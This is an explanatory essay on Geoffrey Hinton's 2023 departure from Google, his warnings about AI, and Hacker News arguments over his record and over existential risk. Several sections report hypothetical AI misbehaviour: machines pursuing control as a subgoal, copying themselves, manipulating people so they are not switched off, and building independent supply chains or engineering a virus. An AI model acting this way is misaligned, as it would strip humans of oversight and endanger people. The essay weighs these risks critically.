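# Hacker News on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his AI warnings, May 2023

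## What Hinton said on 1 May 2023, and how Hacker News works

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Readers posted the story on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and argued for the rest of the month about whether he was right, what his motives were and why he had waited so long. To judge those arguments, a reader needs to know what Hinton had said, which varied a little from one interview to the next, and how the site's votes and rules determine which comments a visitor sees.

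### Hinton and the interview

Hinton was 75 and had worked on neural networks since 1972, when he was a graduate student in Edinburgh and few researchers believed in the idea. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns skills from data by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. In 1986 he and two colleagues published a paper on backpropagation, now the standard way to train neural networks. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits him with popularising the method, not inventing it. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and for the next decade Hinton split his time between Google and the university.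 Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

The Times reporter, Cade Metz, had talked with Hinton at length in Toronto the week before. Hinton's most immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". His next worry was jobs. He thought chatbots mostly helped workers in 2023 but could eventually replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do routine tasks.

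His more distant fears concerned the behaviour of the systems themselves. He told Metz that AI systems often pick up unexpected behaviour from the huge amounts of data they learn from, and that this becomes dangerous once people let them run code the systems have written. In May 2023 this practice was new, and a few experimental projects, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, connected a chatbot to other programs so that it could string simple tasks together. Hinton also feared autonomous weapons, which he called "robot soldiers". The possibility of machines more intelligent than people underlay these fears. He had once thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but said, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

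Hinton gave the Times no new figure. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, published the same week, reports a tentative forecast of 5 to 20 years. In a PBS television interview on 9 May, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he compared prediction to looking into fog, where one sees clearly up to a certain distance and nothing beyond it. He put that distance at about five years.

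Hinton was gloomy about remedies. He expected the race between Google, Microsoft and others to become a worldwide race that only some sort of global regulation could stop. He doubted that regulation would work because, unlike with nuclear weapons, he said, nobody can tell whether a company or country is working on AI in secret. The best hope he could offer Metz was that leading scientists would work together on ways to control the technology, and he thought companies should not scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it. Over the following days he mentioned more encouraging precedents: the ban on chemical weapons, which had mostly held, and the Cold War, when rival governments cooperated to avoid a nuclear war that none of them wanted. A shared fear gives governments a reason to sign a treaty but does not help them detect a secret programme, which was the difficulty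 he had raised with Metz.

The article also reported that a part of him regretted his life's work. Two days later he told an audience that Metz had "tried very hard" to get him to say so and that he had conceded "maybe slight regrets". He corrected a second point on the day of publication, denying that he had left to criticise Google, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

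Metz's Times article covers Hinton's conclusions in much more detail than his reasons. Readers could judge the warnings about fakes and jobs for themselves, because these extended what chatbots and image generators could already do. But the article gives very little of the argument for his most disputed claim, that machines might soon surpass people. Metz reports only Hinton's impression of recent progress and one remark, that what goes on in these systems may be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". He adds that many other experts, including many of Hinton's own students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical.

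### Why he thought digital systems might learn better than brains

Hinton explained his argument over the next few days. On 2 May, MIT Technology Review published a long interview with him by Will Douglas Heaven (2023), *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build*, and on 3 May he spoke by video at the magazine's EmTech Digital conference. He said he had built neural networks for about 50 years, partly to understand the brain, and had assumed that they would improve as they became more like it. He changed his mind because of large language models, which are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A Google model called PaLM had surprised him by explaining why jokes were funny, which was his private test of understanding. He then told GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that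 some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. It advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

Hinton told Heaven that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. In his talk the next day, he said a thousand times more. He reasoned that if a network can hold more knowledge in a hundredth as many connections, it might have a better way of learning.

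That way of learning is backpropagation, which Hinton explains for a general audience in the transcript of the talk, MIT Technology Review's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. Suppose a network has to say whether a picture shows a bird. Its weights start out random, so its first answer is no better than a guess, say a probability of 0.5. The training program then calculates which small change to each weight would push the answer up to 0.501, and makes those changes. It does this by sending the gap between the answer and the truth backwards through the layers, which gives the method its name. After many pictures, some units respond to edges, others to combinations of edges that might be a beak or an eye, and others to a bird's head. Hinton thinks the brain probably does not learn like this.

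The comparison is suggestive but weaker than the figures imply. It counts only knowledge that people write down, and a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may explain its store of facts as much as the quality of its learning does. Heaven raised a similar objection, that neural networks need vast amounts of data and energy while people pick up new skills quickly. Hinton replied that people lose this advantage when compared with an already trained model, which can often learn a new task from a handful of examples. That is a reasonable comparison, since an adult also starts with years of learning, but it leaves out driving, walking and imagining the future, which Heaven noted that brains still did better.

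Hinton's other argument was about how machines share knowledge, and it does not depend on any estimate of how much a machine knows. Because a digital model is a list of numbers, engineers can run 10,000 identical copies of it on different computers and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates changes to its weights, and all of them then adopt the average of those changes, so every copy learns from all the data. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. They have to share knowledge in sentences. Hinton put the rates at hundreds of bits a second for people and trillions for machines. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying in the talk that passing on "a whole lot of stuff about quantum mechanics" is "a long, painful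 process". He also asked the audience to imagine one doctor who had seen 100 million patients and another who had seen a thousand. The first would notice patterns that the second could not.

Exact copies require digital hardware that is expensive to make and uses far more energy than a brain. With that reservation, Hinton concluded that neural networks were "a new and better form of intelligence". This is the most solid part of his case because it rests on how digital computers work rather than on a guess about the future. It explains how machines could come to learn more than people do, but gives no reason to expect that they would act against people. After listening for an hour, Heaven wrote that he still could not make the jump from language models to "robot overlords". To reach that conclusion, Hinton needed further premises, among them that a machine able to set its own subgoals (intermediate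 aims that help with almost any final aim) would soon find that gaining more control is a useful subgoal. He called the result "the existential threat", usually known as existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT had been open to the public for five months when the interview appeared. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, had added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, threatening Google's main business. Google had responded in March with its own chatbot, Bard. Hinton told Metz that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. In his talk he said that Google had invented the transformer, the network design on which chatbots depend, and that for several years from around 2017 it kept its best systems from the public, partly to protect its reputation. He said such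 restraint can last only while one company is ahead, and that Google had little choice but to release its own systems once OpenAI had built similar ones and Microsoft had released them.

The pause letter, an open letter published in March 2023, had already asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because of "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it at first, and the total had passed 27,000 by the time Brown wrote about Hinton's talk. Associated Press' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Hinton's fellow prizewinner Bengio among the signatories. Several days after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society,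 issued a milder warning.

Hinton signed neither letter. Metz reports this alongside Hinton's explanation that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned, which makes discretion look like the reason. After resigning, Hinton gave a different one. He told PBS that the pause was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful in medicine, materials science and weather forecasting for anyone to stop it, and he told CNN that China would carry on if the United States stopped. On 3 May he said that halting development "might be a rational thing to do" but was not going to happen, so there was no point in signing petitions for it. He wanted to shift resources towards work on AI's dangers, which by his rough estimate received 1 percent of the money while 99 percent went into making AI more capable. He thought the split should be nearer to half and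 half.

### How Hacker News works

Hacker News opened in 2007 and belongs to Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. Sam Altman, who headed OpenAI in 2023, was Y Combinator's president until 2019. The site's staff describe themselves as editorially independent of Y Combinator, and Hacker News says in its FAQ that they moderate less when a Y Combinator company is the topic.

Anyone can read the site, but only registered users can post or vote. A submission is a link or a question that a user posts. The comments under it form a thread, with each reply indented beneath the comment it answers. Users can vote a submission up but not down, and the score shown beside it is called its points. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), new submissions go onto a chronological list and enter the ranked list only after their score passes a minimum. The top 30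 or so submissions on the ranked list form the front page, which most visitors see first.

The basic ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of the time since a user posted it. If that power were 2, a story would need four times the points to keep its place when its age doubled. News therefore sinks within a day or so unless votes keep arriving quickly. Complaints from users, known as flags, also affect the order, as do moderators' decisions and software that pushes down overheated discussions. *How ranking works* (2013) recalculated the scores of the top ten stories in November 2013 and found three of them lower than their votes and age implied. A story's place on the page is thus a poor guide to its popularity, especially when the subject makes people angry.

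The same formula orders the comments in a thread, where users with enough karma (roughly, the votes their own posts have earned) can also vote comments down. A comment that loses votes fades to grey. Enough flags will kill a comment, which hides it from most readers, though other users can vouch for it and bring it back. Under the site's guidelines, in their 2026 wording, commenters should answer the argument instead of calling names, reply to the strongest plausible reading of what someone has said, and avoid "shallow dismissals, especially of other people's work". Altman (2015), in *New Hacker News Guideline*, announced a rule against "gratuitous negativity" and left enforcement largely to the users. The comments that remain easy to see in a thread about Hinton have probably passed through this filter, so they may contain more reasoning and less abuse than the full set of comments people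 posted.

Moderators bury repeat submissions of a story that has recently had attention, so discussion of a news event tends to gather in a few large threads. Each thread closes to new comments after two weeks. Anyone who wanted to keep arguing about Hinton in the second half of May needed a new submission.

A Hacker News thread is good evidence of which arguments people made and how others answered them, but not of what most readers thought. It shows, for example, whether an accusation met a factual reply and whether the accuser gave way. An upvote on the Times story may mean agreement with Hinton or only that the voter found the news worth discussing, and people who disagreed with him could not vote the story down. Most visitors also never vote; *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a study of the similar site Reddit, estimates that only a very small number of daily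 visitors do. The researchers also found that votes they cast at random on posts and comments affected the scores those items later received, so a comment at the top of a thread may owe its position partly to a few early votes. An argument that nobody answered may have convinced its readers or been posted after they had left.

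## The front-page threads: credibility, motive and timing

Hacker News users submitted the news of Hinton's departure more than once. A Telegram channel called Hacker News, which reposts links from the site to about 25,000 subscribers, carried the Times article under the newspaper's own headline, "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Five posts later, the channel carried a report by The Verge, a technology news site, under the title "Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and can now speak freely about his AI concern". The Verge's own headline was "Nobody wants to be another Oppenheimer", a reference to the physicist who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The Hacker News title drops the hint of guilt and suggests that Google had kept Hinton quiet. Subscribers reacted to both posts with emoji, but these reactions do not show how either submission fared on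 Hacker News itself.

A third submission, on 8 May, was titled "'Godfather of AI' says its threat is 'more urgent' than climate change", according to theteams.kr (2023), a website that lists Hacker News titles by date. Hinton had made the comparison to the news agency Reuters three days earlier. The Reuters report, as it appears in Inquirer's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), was more cautious, saying that AI "could pose" such a threat. Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, changed "more urgent" to "bigger", which shifts the claim from how soon people need to act to how much harm to expect. Daniel's headline also quotes Hinton as saying "It's not at all clear what you should do", which sounds more like a worry about the lack of remedies than a ranking of disasters.

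The comments and points of the three May threads were not available. But what Hinton said and did is relevant to three questions the story raised: whether building neural networks made him an authority on their dangers, why he left Google, and why he had not spoken up sooner.

### An authority on the dangers?

Hinton's decades of research qualified him to judge how neural networks learn and how far they might improve, but much less to predict what hospitals, employers or governments would do with them. His best-known forecast, about radiologists (doctors who interpret medical scans), was wrong because he misjudged what hospitals would do with the technology.

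In 2016 Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the edge of a cliff and not yet looked down. He said it was "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better ...", then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He advised that training of new radiologists stop immediately. A doctor who was in college at the time quotes the forecast in The New Republic and writes that it led to many articles in the late 2010s announcing the end of radiology. The doctor knew a few people who chose other careers because of those articles.

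Hinton predicted how well software would perform by 2021, or 2026 at the latest, and assumed that better software would mean fewer radiologists. That assumption was wrong: eight years after the forecast, the New Republic's doctor described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with some centres months behind on their scans, and hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2026. The Decoder, a news site about AI, points out that the consequences for patients could have been severe if medicine had taken Hinton's advice. His prediction about performance is harder to judge. The doctor wrote that deep learning could not do what a radiologist does, but he was assessing the whole job, and Hinton later said he had been thinking only of reading scans.

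He gave that account in an interview some years afterwards and admitted two mistakes. He had expected more efficient radiologists to mean fewer of them, without allowing for the possibility that hospitals might order more scans instead. He had also based his picture of the profession on a single former student, who had a medical degree, did not much like people and had found a job interpreting images all day. In May 2023 a participant in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quoted a Canadian report with a different prediction, that a doctor and an algorithm together would do better than either alone because they make different kinds of mistakes.

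This failure counts most heavily against what Hinton told the Times about jobs. His prediction that chatbots would replace paralegals and translators also assumes that a system able to do a task can replace the person who does it. The failure counts less against his claim that digital systems may learn better than brains, which concerns the networks themselves. By his own admission, he had also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how far off machines smarter than people were. Someone who has erred both ways should give a wide range of dates in his forecasts, as Hinton did in 2023 after finding the answer obvious in 2016. Nobody had a track record of predicting whether machines smarter than people would turn against them.

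### Why he left Google

Metz wrote near the start of his article that Hinton had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics" who say the big technology companies are racing toward danger. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" and that Google "has acted very responsibly". After someone called the New York Times garbage, he softened his objection. In later tweets, reproduced by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, he wrote "Maybe I over-reacted", called the paper "definitely not garbage" and explained that he was "just correcting a nuance". He did not accuse Metz of misquoting him in these tweets. He was worried that readers might infer he was criticizing Google, which they could easily do because Google was among the companies in the race.

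Hinton could think Google had behaved better than its rivals and still find his job an obstacle, because an employee's public warnings that AI may escape human control could harm the company's business. The Associated Press text carried by Fast Company Middle East quotes his explanation: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He was describing a limit that came with the salary, which is different from saying that Google had silenced him.

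His praise for the company deserves a little scepticism. TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google, Voices Concern Over Dangers* (2023) reports that he told the BBC he had "some good things" to say about Google, which would be more credible if he did not work there. That may be true, but he had only just left after ten years, and Google had bought his company. The tweet was also more generous than his remark to Metz that Google had been a proper steward until the previous year.

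In an interview that the blogger paserbyp (2023) copied out on 6 May, Hinton gave several reasons for leaving, the first being that he was 75 and "it was time to retire". Brown also reports his age as part of the reason, alongside his change of mind about digital intelligence. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the job was only part-time. A passage of the Times article, quoted in the Scanalyst forum thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he gave notice in April and spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the Thursday before the article appeared. Hinton would not discuss the call in public.

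All this looks more like a retirement that Hinton used as an occasion to speak than a resignation in protest. He gave up a part-time job at 75, a smaller sacrifice than a mid-career colleague would make by leaving, so his departure is weak evidence of how worried he was. His statements while he still worked for Google are better evidence.

### Why he had not spoken sooner

A reader commenting on TechPowerUp's report asked, "So 40 years ago he had no concerns?" The fuller charge is that Hinton collected the prizes and the money first and warned people afterwards. Critics elsewhere added that he had not backed Timnit Gebru, a researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

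Hinton had voiced his central worry years earlier. A commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* quoted him from a November 2015 New Yorker article on Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied, "That is like asking if a child can control his parents." He acknowledged that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but thought that the less intelligent party had rarely controlled the more intelligent one.

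Hinton had been at Google for more than two years by then. The remark shows that his concerns predated his retirement, but it invites a harsher complaint, that he saw the problem and carried on. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Metz reports that he no longer says this. The LessWrong commenter wrote, "Hinton seems to be more responsible now!"

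Hinton's best defence is that he believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. On that timeline, researchers would have had decades to work out how to control them, and one more paper on neural networks in 2015 would have put nobody in immediate danger. The defence covers only the period when he held that belief, but PaLM and GPT-4, the systems that changed his mind, appeared in 2022 and 2023, so by that reckoning he waited about a year at most.

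In March 2023, while still a Google employee, Hinton told the American broadcaster CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Members of the Scanalyst forum were discussing the interview in early April, weeks before the Times article. One of them later recalled that Ray Kurzweil, who has worked at Google since 2012, had made a public prediction about human-level AI in 2014, so Google evidently tolerated talk about timetables. However, Hinton had told CBS very little about extinction. Leaving Google freed him to argue the point at length and to talk about the race between companies, including Google.

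Hinton told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This is probably true of backpropagation, because he popularised the method rather than inventing it. But it does not answer the complaint that between 2015 and 2022 a scientist of his standing could have pressed for research on control, while the field was still small. He seems to have conceded this by calling it an excuse.

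### Hacker News on Hinton in September 2025

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. His authority was still in dispute the following September, when a user submitted a Financial Times interview with him to Hacker News. The submission had 41 points and about 120 comments in the copy kept by Frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News.

Early in the discussion, a user called nradov described Hinton as "the same clown" who had wanted to stop training radiologists, and advised others not to waste time on his predictions. The site's moderator, dang, objected to the name-calling and said the comment "would be fine without that first bit". Another user, chubot, made the case at greater length, quoting the 2016 forecast and citing a ranking that put radiology seventh among the best-paid jobs of 2025. Chubot thought the tone was as bad as the error, because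 respected scientists do not usually talk with such confidence.

Several people defended Hinton. One noted that 2026 had not yet arrived, but conceded that the forecast would probably fail. Dinfinity argued that AI would certainly become better at diagnosis, but that hospitals adopt new technology slowly, the law treats a machine's mistakes differently from a doctor's, and reading images had not advanced as fast as language had. Chubot answered that none of this implied fewer radiologists. Chubot expected the job to change, as programming had changed with search engines, and said Hinton would not turn out to be right "with ANY amount of time". Chubot's argument was stronger, because more time might bear out Hinton's forecast of what software can do without reducing the number of radiologists hospitals need.

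A user called theologic suggested trusting Hinton on what the technology can do but looking elsewhere for how fast an industry will adopt it, a distinction that fits the record well. Someone else called the wider trust in him a "halo effect", since helping to create a technology does not make anyone an expert on its economic impact. Much of the thread concerned Hinton's economic claim in the interview that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and that profits would rise hugely. One commenter doubted the profits, reasoning that if any firm can replace its staff with AI, its competitors can too, and will undercut it. Someone replied that if costs fall and revenue stays the same, profit goes up. The doubter answered that revenue would not stay the same for long once rivals had copied the idea.

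The argument over his scientific standing was cruder and less accurate. A user called nurettin suspected him of riding on the success of others, among them LeCun and the AI company DeepMind, although Hinton's 1986 paper on backpropagation predates DeepMind by more than 20 years. An indignant defender replied that Hinton had been LeCun's PhD adviser, which is also wrong, as LeCun joined his laboratory only after finishing his doctorate. Another user, gobdovan, found Hinton "too speculative and inconsistent" and preferred Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. But Russell has also warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, so this objection to Hinton did not rebut his warning.

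One commenter thanked Hinton for his contributions, told him that he did not need to be a "thought leader", and wrote, "Enjoy your retirement." His reasons for leaving Google came up once more at the very end, when a user called staticman2 quoted his May 2023 tweet about speaking without considering the effect on Google and asked whether he was now claiming that he had left "to watch Netflix". Nobody replied. The two explanations did not really conflict, since Hinton had already put retirement first among his reasons in the week he left.

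## The argument over existential risk in a later thread

The 2025 thread was mostly about Hinton's record, but an earlier Hacker News exchange dealt with his most serious claim, that AI could escape human control and end in catastrophe. The exchange dates from around mid-May 2023, judging by its post number, which Hacker News assigns in order. One participant mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the term "cambrian explosion" about start-ups. The submission was therefore probably about Altman's testimony to the US Senate on 16 May, although none of the comments names the hearing. The surviving copy leaves out user names and does not show who was replying to whom, so comments that seem to come from different people may be by the same person.

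### Altman's testimony

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Bartz and Dastin's *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI* reported that his written testimony also offered a milder option, requiring such systems to be registered.

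He also wanted international rules, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. He pointed to the small number of suitable chips and to American power over the companies in the supply chain. This partly answers Hinton's worry that nobody could detect a secret AI programme, because a large programme needs chips that only a few firms can supply.

Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not spell out the gravest risks, though he had spoken of them before, according to *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*. Most of the hearing was about jobs, bias, privacy, elections and copyright, and Marcus said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks, was some 50 years away. The hearing gave Hacker News users little material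 for an argument about extinction, but Hinton had supplied plenty in the previous two weeks.

### A list of worried experts

The exchange opens with a passage from Hinton's BBC interview, in which he called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary" and warned that authoritarian leaders could use them to manipulate voters. A commenter agreed that people could do bad things with the technology. But people who believed that the singularity was near, that ChatGPT would take everyone's job and that world destruction was coming were, the commenter wrote, "on hard drugs". (The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.)

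One commenter replied with a list of people who expected something like a singularity fairly soon and worried that it might end in ruin, though not all of them thought ruin was the most likely outcome. The commenter listed Hinton, Stuart Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Demis Hassabis, with quotes from each. Schmidhuber helped invent the LSTM, a neural network design used for text and speech before the transformer replaced it, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind.

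This refutes the insult and also answers a claim by Yann LeCun, whom *Will AI kill everyone?* quotes as saying that the people terrified of advanced AI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". It is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because the four men made different arguments, and any one of them could be right and the others wrong. Hassabis said only that this was a critical moment, that developers should not "move fast and break things", and that some damage might be impossible to repair. Russell argued that intelligence is the power to shape the world, so machines more intelligent than people would also be more powerful, but he thought a different approach to building AI could keep it beneficial. Schmidhuber expected that once somebody published a recipe for self-improving AI, users would give their systems conflicting goals, and the systems whose goals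 best helped them to multiply would dominate. The quotations also don't support the fear about jobs, which the first commenter had grouped with the others. Hinton told his EmTech audience that he did not consider himself an expert on that subject.

The list also leaves out experts who disagreed, above all LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. In June the journalist Harry Lambert asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his position, and he replied, "Yann thinks its rubbish," according to Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023). Hinton thought they disagreed mainly about whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. LeCun believed that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton called this "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. His objection is not as strong as it sounds,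 because astrophysicists have spent their lives acting on other things.

Hinton did not treat disaster as certain either. Sotala (2023) gathered his statements in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* because some people doubted that he was worried at all. In one, Hinton says that an optimist might put the chance of a relative falling seriously ill or being hit by a car at 5 percent and a pessimist might call it guaranteed, while a mildly depressed person says about 40 percent and is usually right. He described himself as mildly depressed. The 40 percent applies to the illness or car accident, and he gave no figure for AI.

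### The subgoal argument

The Hinton passage on the list was about robots that can set their own subgoals. He said that in biology, getting more energy almost always helps, so the robots might begin with "Let's reroute all the electricity to my chips." Another useful subgoal, he said, would be to make more copies of themselves.

He explained this in his EmTech talk, after Heaven objected that machines would need motives of their own before they could be dangerous. Hinton agreed that this was the right question. He said evolution gave people goals that are very hard to turn off, such as eating, avoiding injury and reproducing. Groups that turn one off tend to disappear, and his example was the Shakers, a religious sect that did not believe in sex. Digital systems did not evolve, so they have no such goals. If people can put the right ones in, he said, "maybe it'll all be okay".

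Hinton expected that somebody would sooner or later give AI the ability to divide a complicated task into subgoals, because a machine that could do this for itself would be more useful than one that needed instructions at every stage. He thought versions of ChatGPT that could call on ChatGPT almost had this ability already. But some subgoals help with nearly every task. A system trying to cure a disease and a system trying to win a war could both use more computers, more electricity and fewer people able to interrupt them, even if neither disliked people or cared about its own survival. Hinton thought such a system would soon work out that more control would help it achieve its other goals. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that if it got "carried away" with this, "we're in trouble". Fortune (2023) reports that the worst case he described to the BBC was somebody like Vladimir Putin deliberately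 giving robots the ability to set subgoals.

Control is often useful, as the argument claims, but Hinton did little to support the further claim about machines getting "carried away" with seeking it. Extra electricity helps with most tasks only up to a point, and a machine painting a house has no use for the output of a power station. For a catastrophe to happen, the machine would need either a goal that more control always serves or a tendency to seek control well past the point of usefulness. It would also have to be able to take that control from people who resist.

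The comparison with biology also has a problem. Living things seek energy partly because ancestors that found more of it left more descendants, and Hinton had stressed that machines have no such history. But his argument does not need the comparison, because a machine that plans well could reason that electricity is useful. If machines did begin to compete and multiply, as Schmidhuber expected, something like natural selection would favour the ones that gathered resources, whatever their designers intended.

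### Off switches

The most substantial objection in the exchange came from a commenter who accepted that networked AI with bad code was a concern but did not think it threatened humanity's existence "so long as we remember that there are off switches". The commenter thought spam and badly designed software could become such a threat only if people gave an algorithm all authority and kept nobody in a position to turn it off. This objection concerns only the last step of the subgoal argument. On this view, a machine might seek more control, but people could stop it before it had enough to matter.

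One reply was to "try turning off the internet". The commenter accepted that people could in principle do so if they all coordinated, just as they could "uninvent" the atom bomb, but thought it ridiculous to assume that dangerous AI would always be easy to turn off. The commenter wrote that several open-source systems as good as Google's were about to be everywhere. This answers the objection without assuming a superhuman machine, since nobody can recall a program once thousands of people have copied it. The argument applied less well to the most powerful systems of 2023, which ran in the data centres of a handful of companies. Altman told the senators that few companies would ever be able to train such systems, and that those companies, including his own, needed "incredible scrutiny", according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*.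 If he was right, a government would at least know which data centres to shut down.

Another reply was that the person with the switch might be malicious. We assume some sanity in the people who control nuclear weapons, the commenter wrote, but AI might not need the resources of a large state, and its owners might not fear retaliation in the same way. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies on the switch alone, but it describes a different danger. The machine does what its owner wants, so the subgoal argument doesn't apply. Whether the owner could threaten everyone alive still depends on how capable the machine is, which was the point in dispute.

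The best reply was about competition. The commenter did not think capitalism could be as bad as a runaway AI, but used it to show how AI could take over "because every single person has incentives to keep it on". The commenter called this a "multi-polar trap", in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that switches off its AI loses business to a rival that keeps its own running. The trap can arise even if every AI obeys its owner, and if some do not, the commenter added, "we're in worse shape." Hinton thought rival governments were in the same position, because each would want AI for weapons.

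This reply explains why people who can reach a switch might not press it. Its weakness is that incentives change once the danger is plain to the people running the machines, which is why Hinton hoped that the United States and China might cooperate against a threat to both. People would still have a reason not to press the switch if the harm built up slowly or fell on somebody else. Another comment described such a case, in which AI goes from doing things for people to "just doing things", and people notice only after the change, having never reached a point where they clearly had to stop. The commenter wanted to stop immediately and start again once people had settled the issues.

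Other replies assumed the ability that the objector doubted. One pointed out that there are "off switches for human existence too", such as a virus that a superintelligence could engineer. That assumes the machine could design and release the virus before anyone noticed. Another imagined an early general AI that hires people to build robots, buys solar panels and builds factories until it can survive without human help. The commenter admitted that this would be hard and would take a long time or many AI minds working together. A follow-up compared the plan to making a sandwich by growing the wheat and raising the pig, when it is easier to earn money and buy one. An AI that trades is easier to imagine, but it still depends on the people who sell it electricity and chips. Hinton acknowledged this dependence in his talk, saying that digital intelligences might keep people around "for a while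 to keep the power stations running".

Hinton's own answer to the off-switch objection was that AI would manipulate people, but nobody in the surviving exchange used it. Heaven had told him that when a chatbot made him uneasy he closed his laptop. Hinton replied that AI systems would have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and everything by Machiavelli. A person facing a much smarter machine, he said, would be like a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and does not realise he can refuse both. The machine would not need to pull any levers if it could get people to pull them. Hinton was still making this argument in October, when *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported his prediction that AI would use such skills to avoid being switched off. The argument also assumes a machine far more persuasive than any person,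 but it does not depend on robots or factories, because the weak point of every off switch is the person in charge of it.

### Hinton on Yudkowsky

The exchange ends with a comment about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for many years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The commenter quoted a Wired interview in which Hinton said he had expected Yudkowsky to sound crazy but had changed his mind after listening to him: "I don't think he's crazy at all." Hinton added that it was "not helpful to talk about bombing data centers". The commenter concluded that Hinton considered "the most extreme guy" merely misguided about remedies, even though Yudkowsky had said something close to the idea that an AI might escape by entering a "quantum Konami code" left in our universe as a joke by whoever is simulating it. (The Konami code is a sequence of buttons that unlocks advantages in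 some video games.) According to the commenter, Yudkowsky also thought that people should entertain nuclear war before giving AI that chance.

The commenter gave no source for the first charge, and the second is a loose version of what Yudkowsky had written that spring. He called for governments to be prepared to attack data centres that broke an international ban on training powerful AI, even at an increased risk of nuclear war, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons. His position is still extreme, and it was fair to ask why Hinton took him seriously. But Hinton approved of Yudkowsky's diagnosis and rejected the bombing in the same remark. Even if Yudkowsky held an odd idea about how an AI might escape, that is little evidence about whether machines would seek control as a subgoal.

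### Later evidence

Much of the disagreement in 2023 was about abilities that AI did not yet have. At EmTech a man in the audience argued that machines could not be an existential threat because they learn only what people teach them and cannot do thought experiments as Einstein did. Hinton replied with the example of AlphaZero, a chess program in which one part judges positions, another suggests moves, and a third plays out what might follow. Without the third part it would still play fairly good chess by something like intuition. He said chatbots were at that stage and internal reasoning "will come". He was right about this. From 2024 developers released models that reason at length before they answer, and models now routinely write and run their own code, the practice that had worried him in the Times. Both abilities would help a machine set and pursue subgoals, but neither shows that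 it would seek control.

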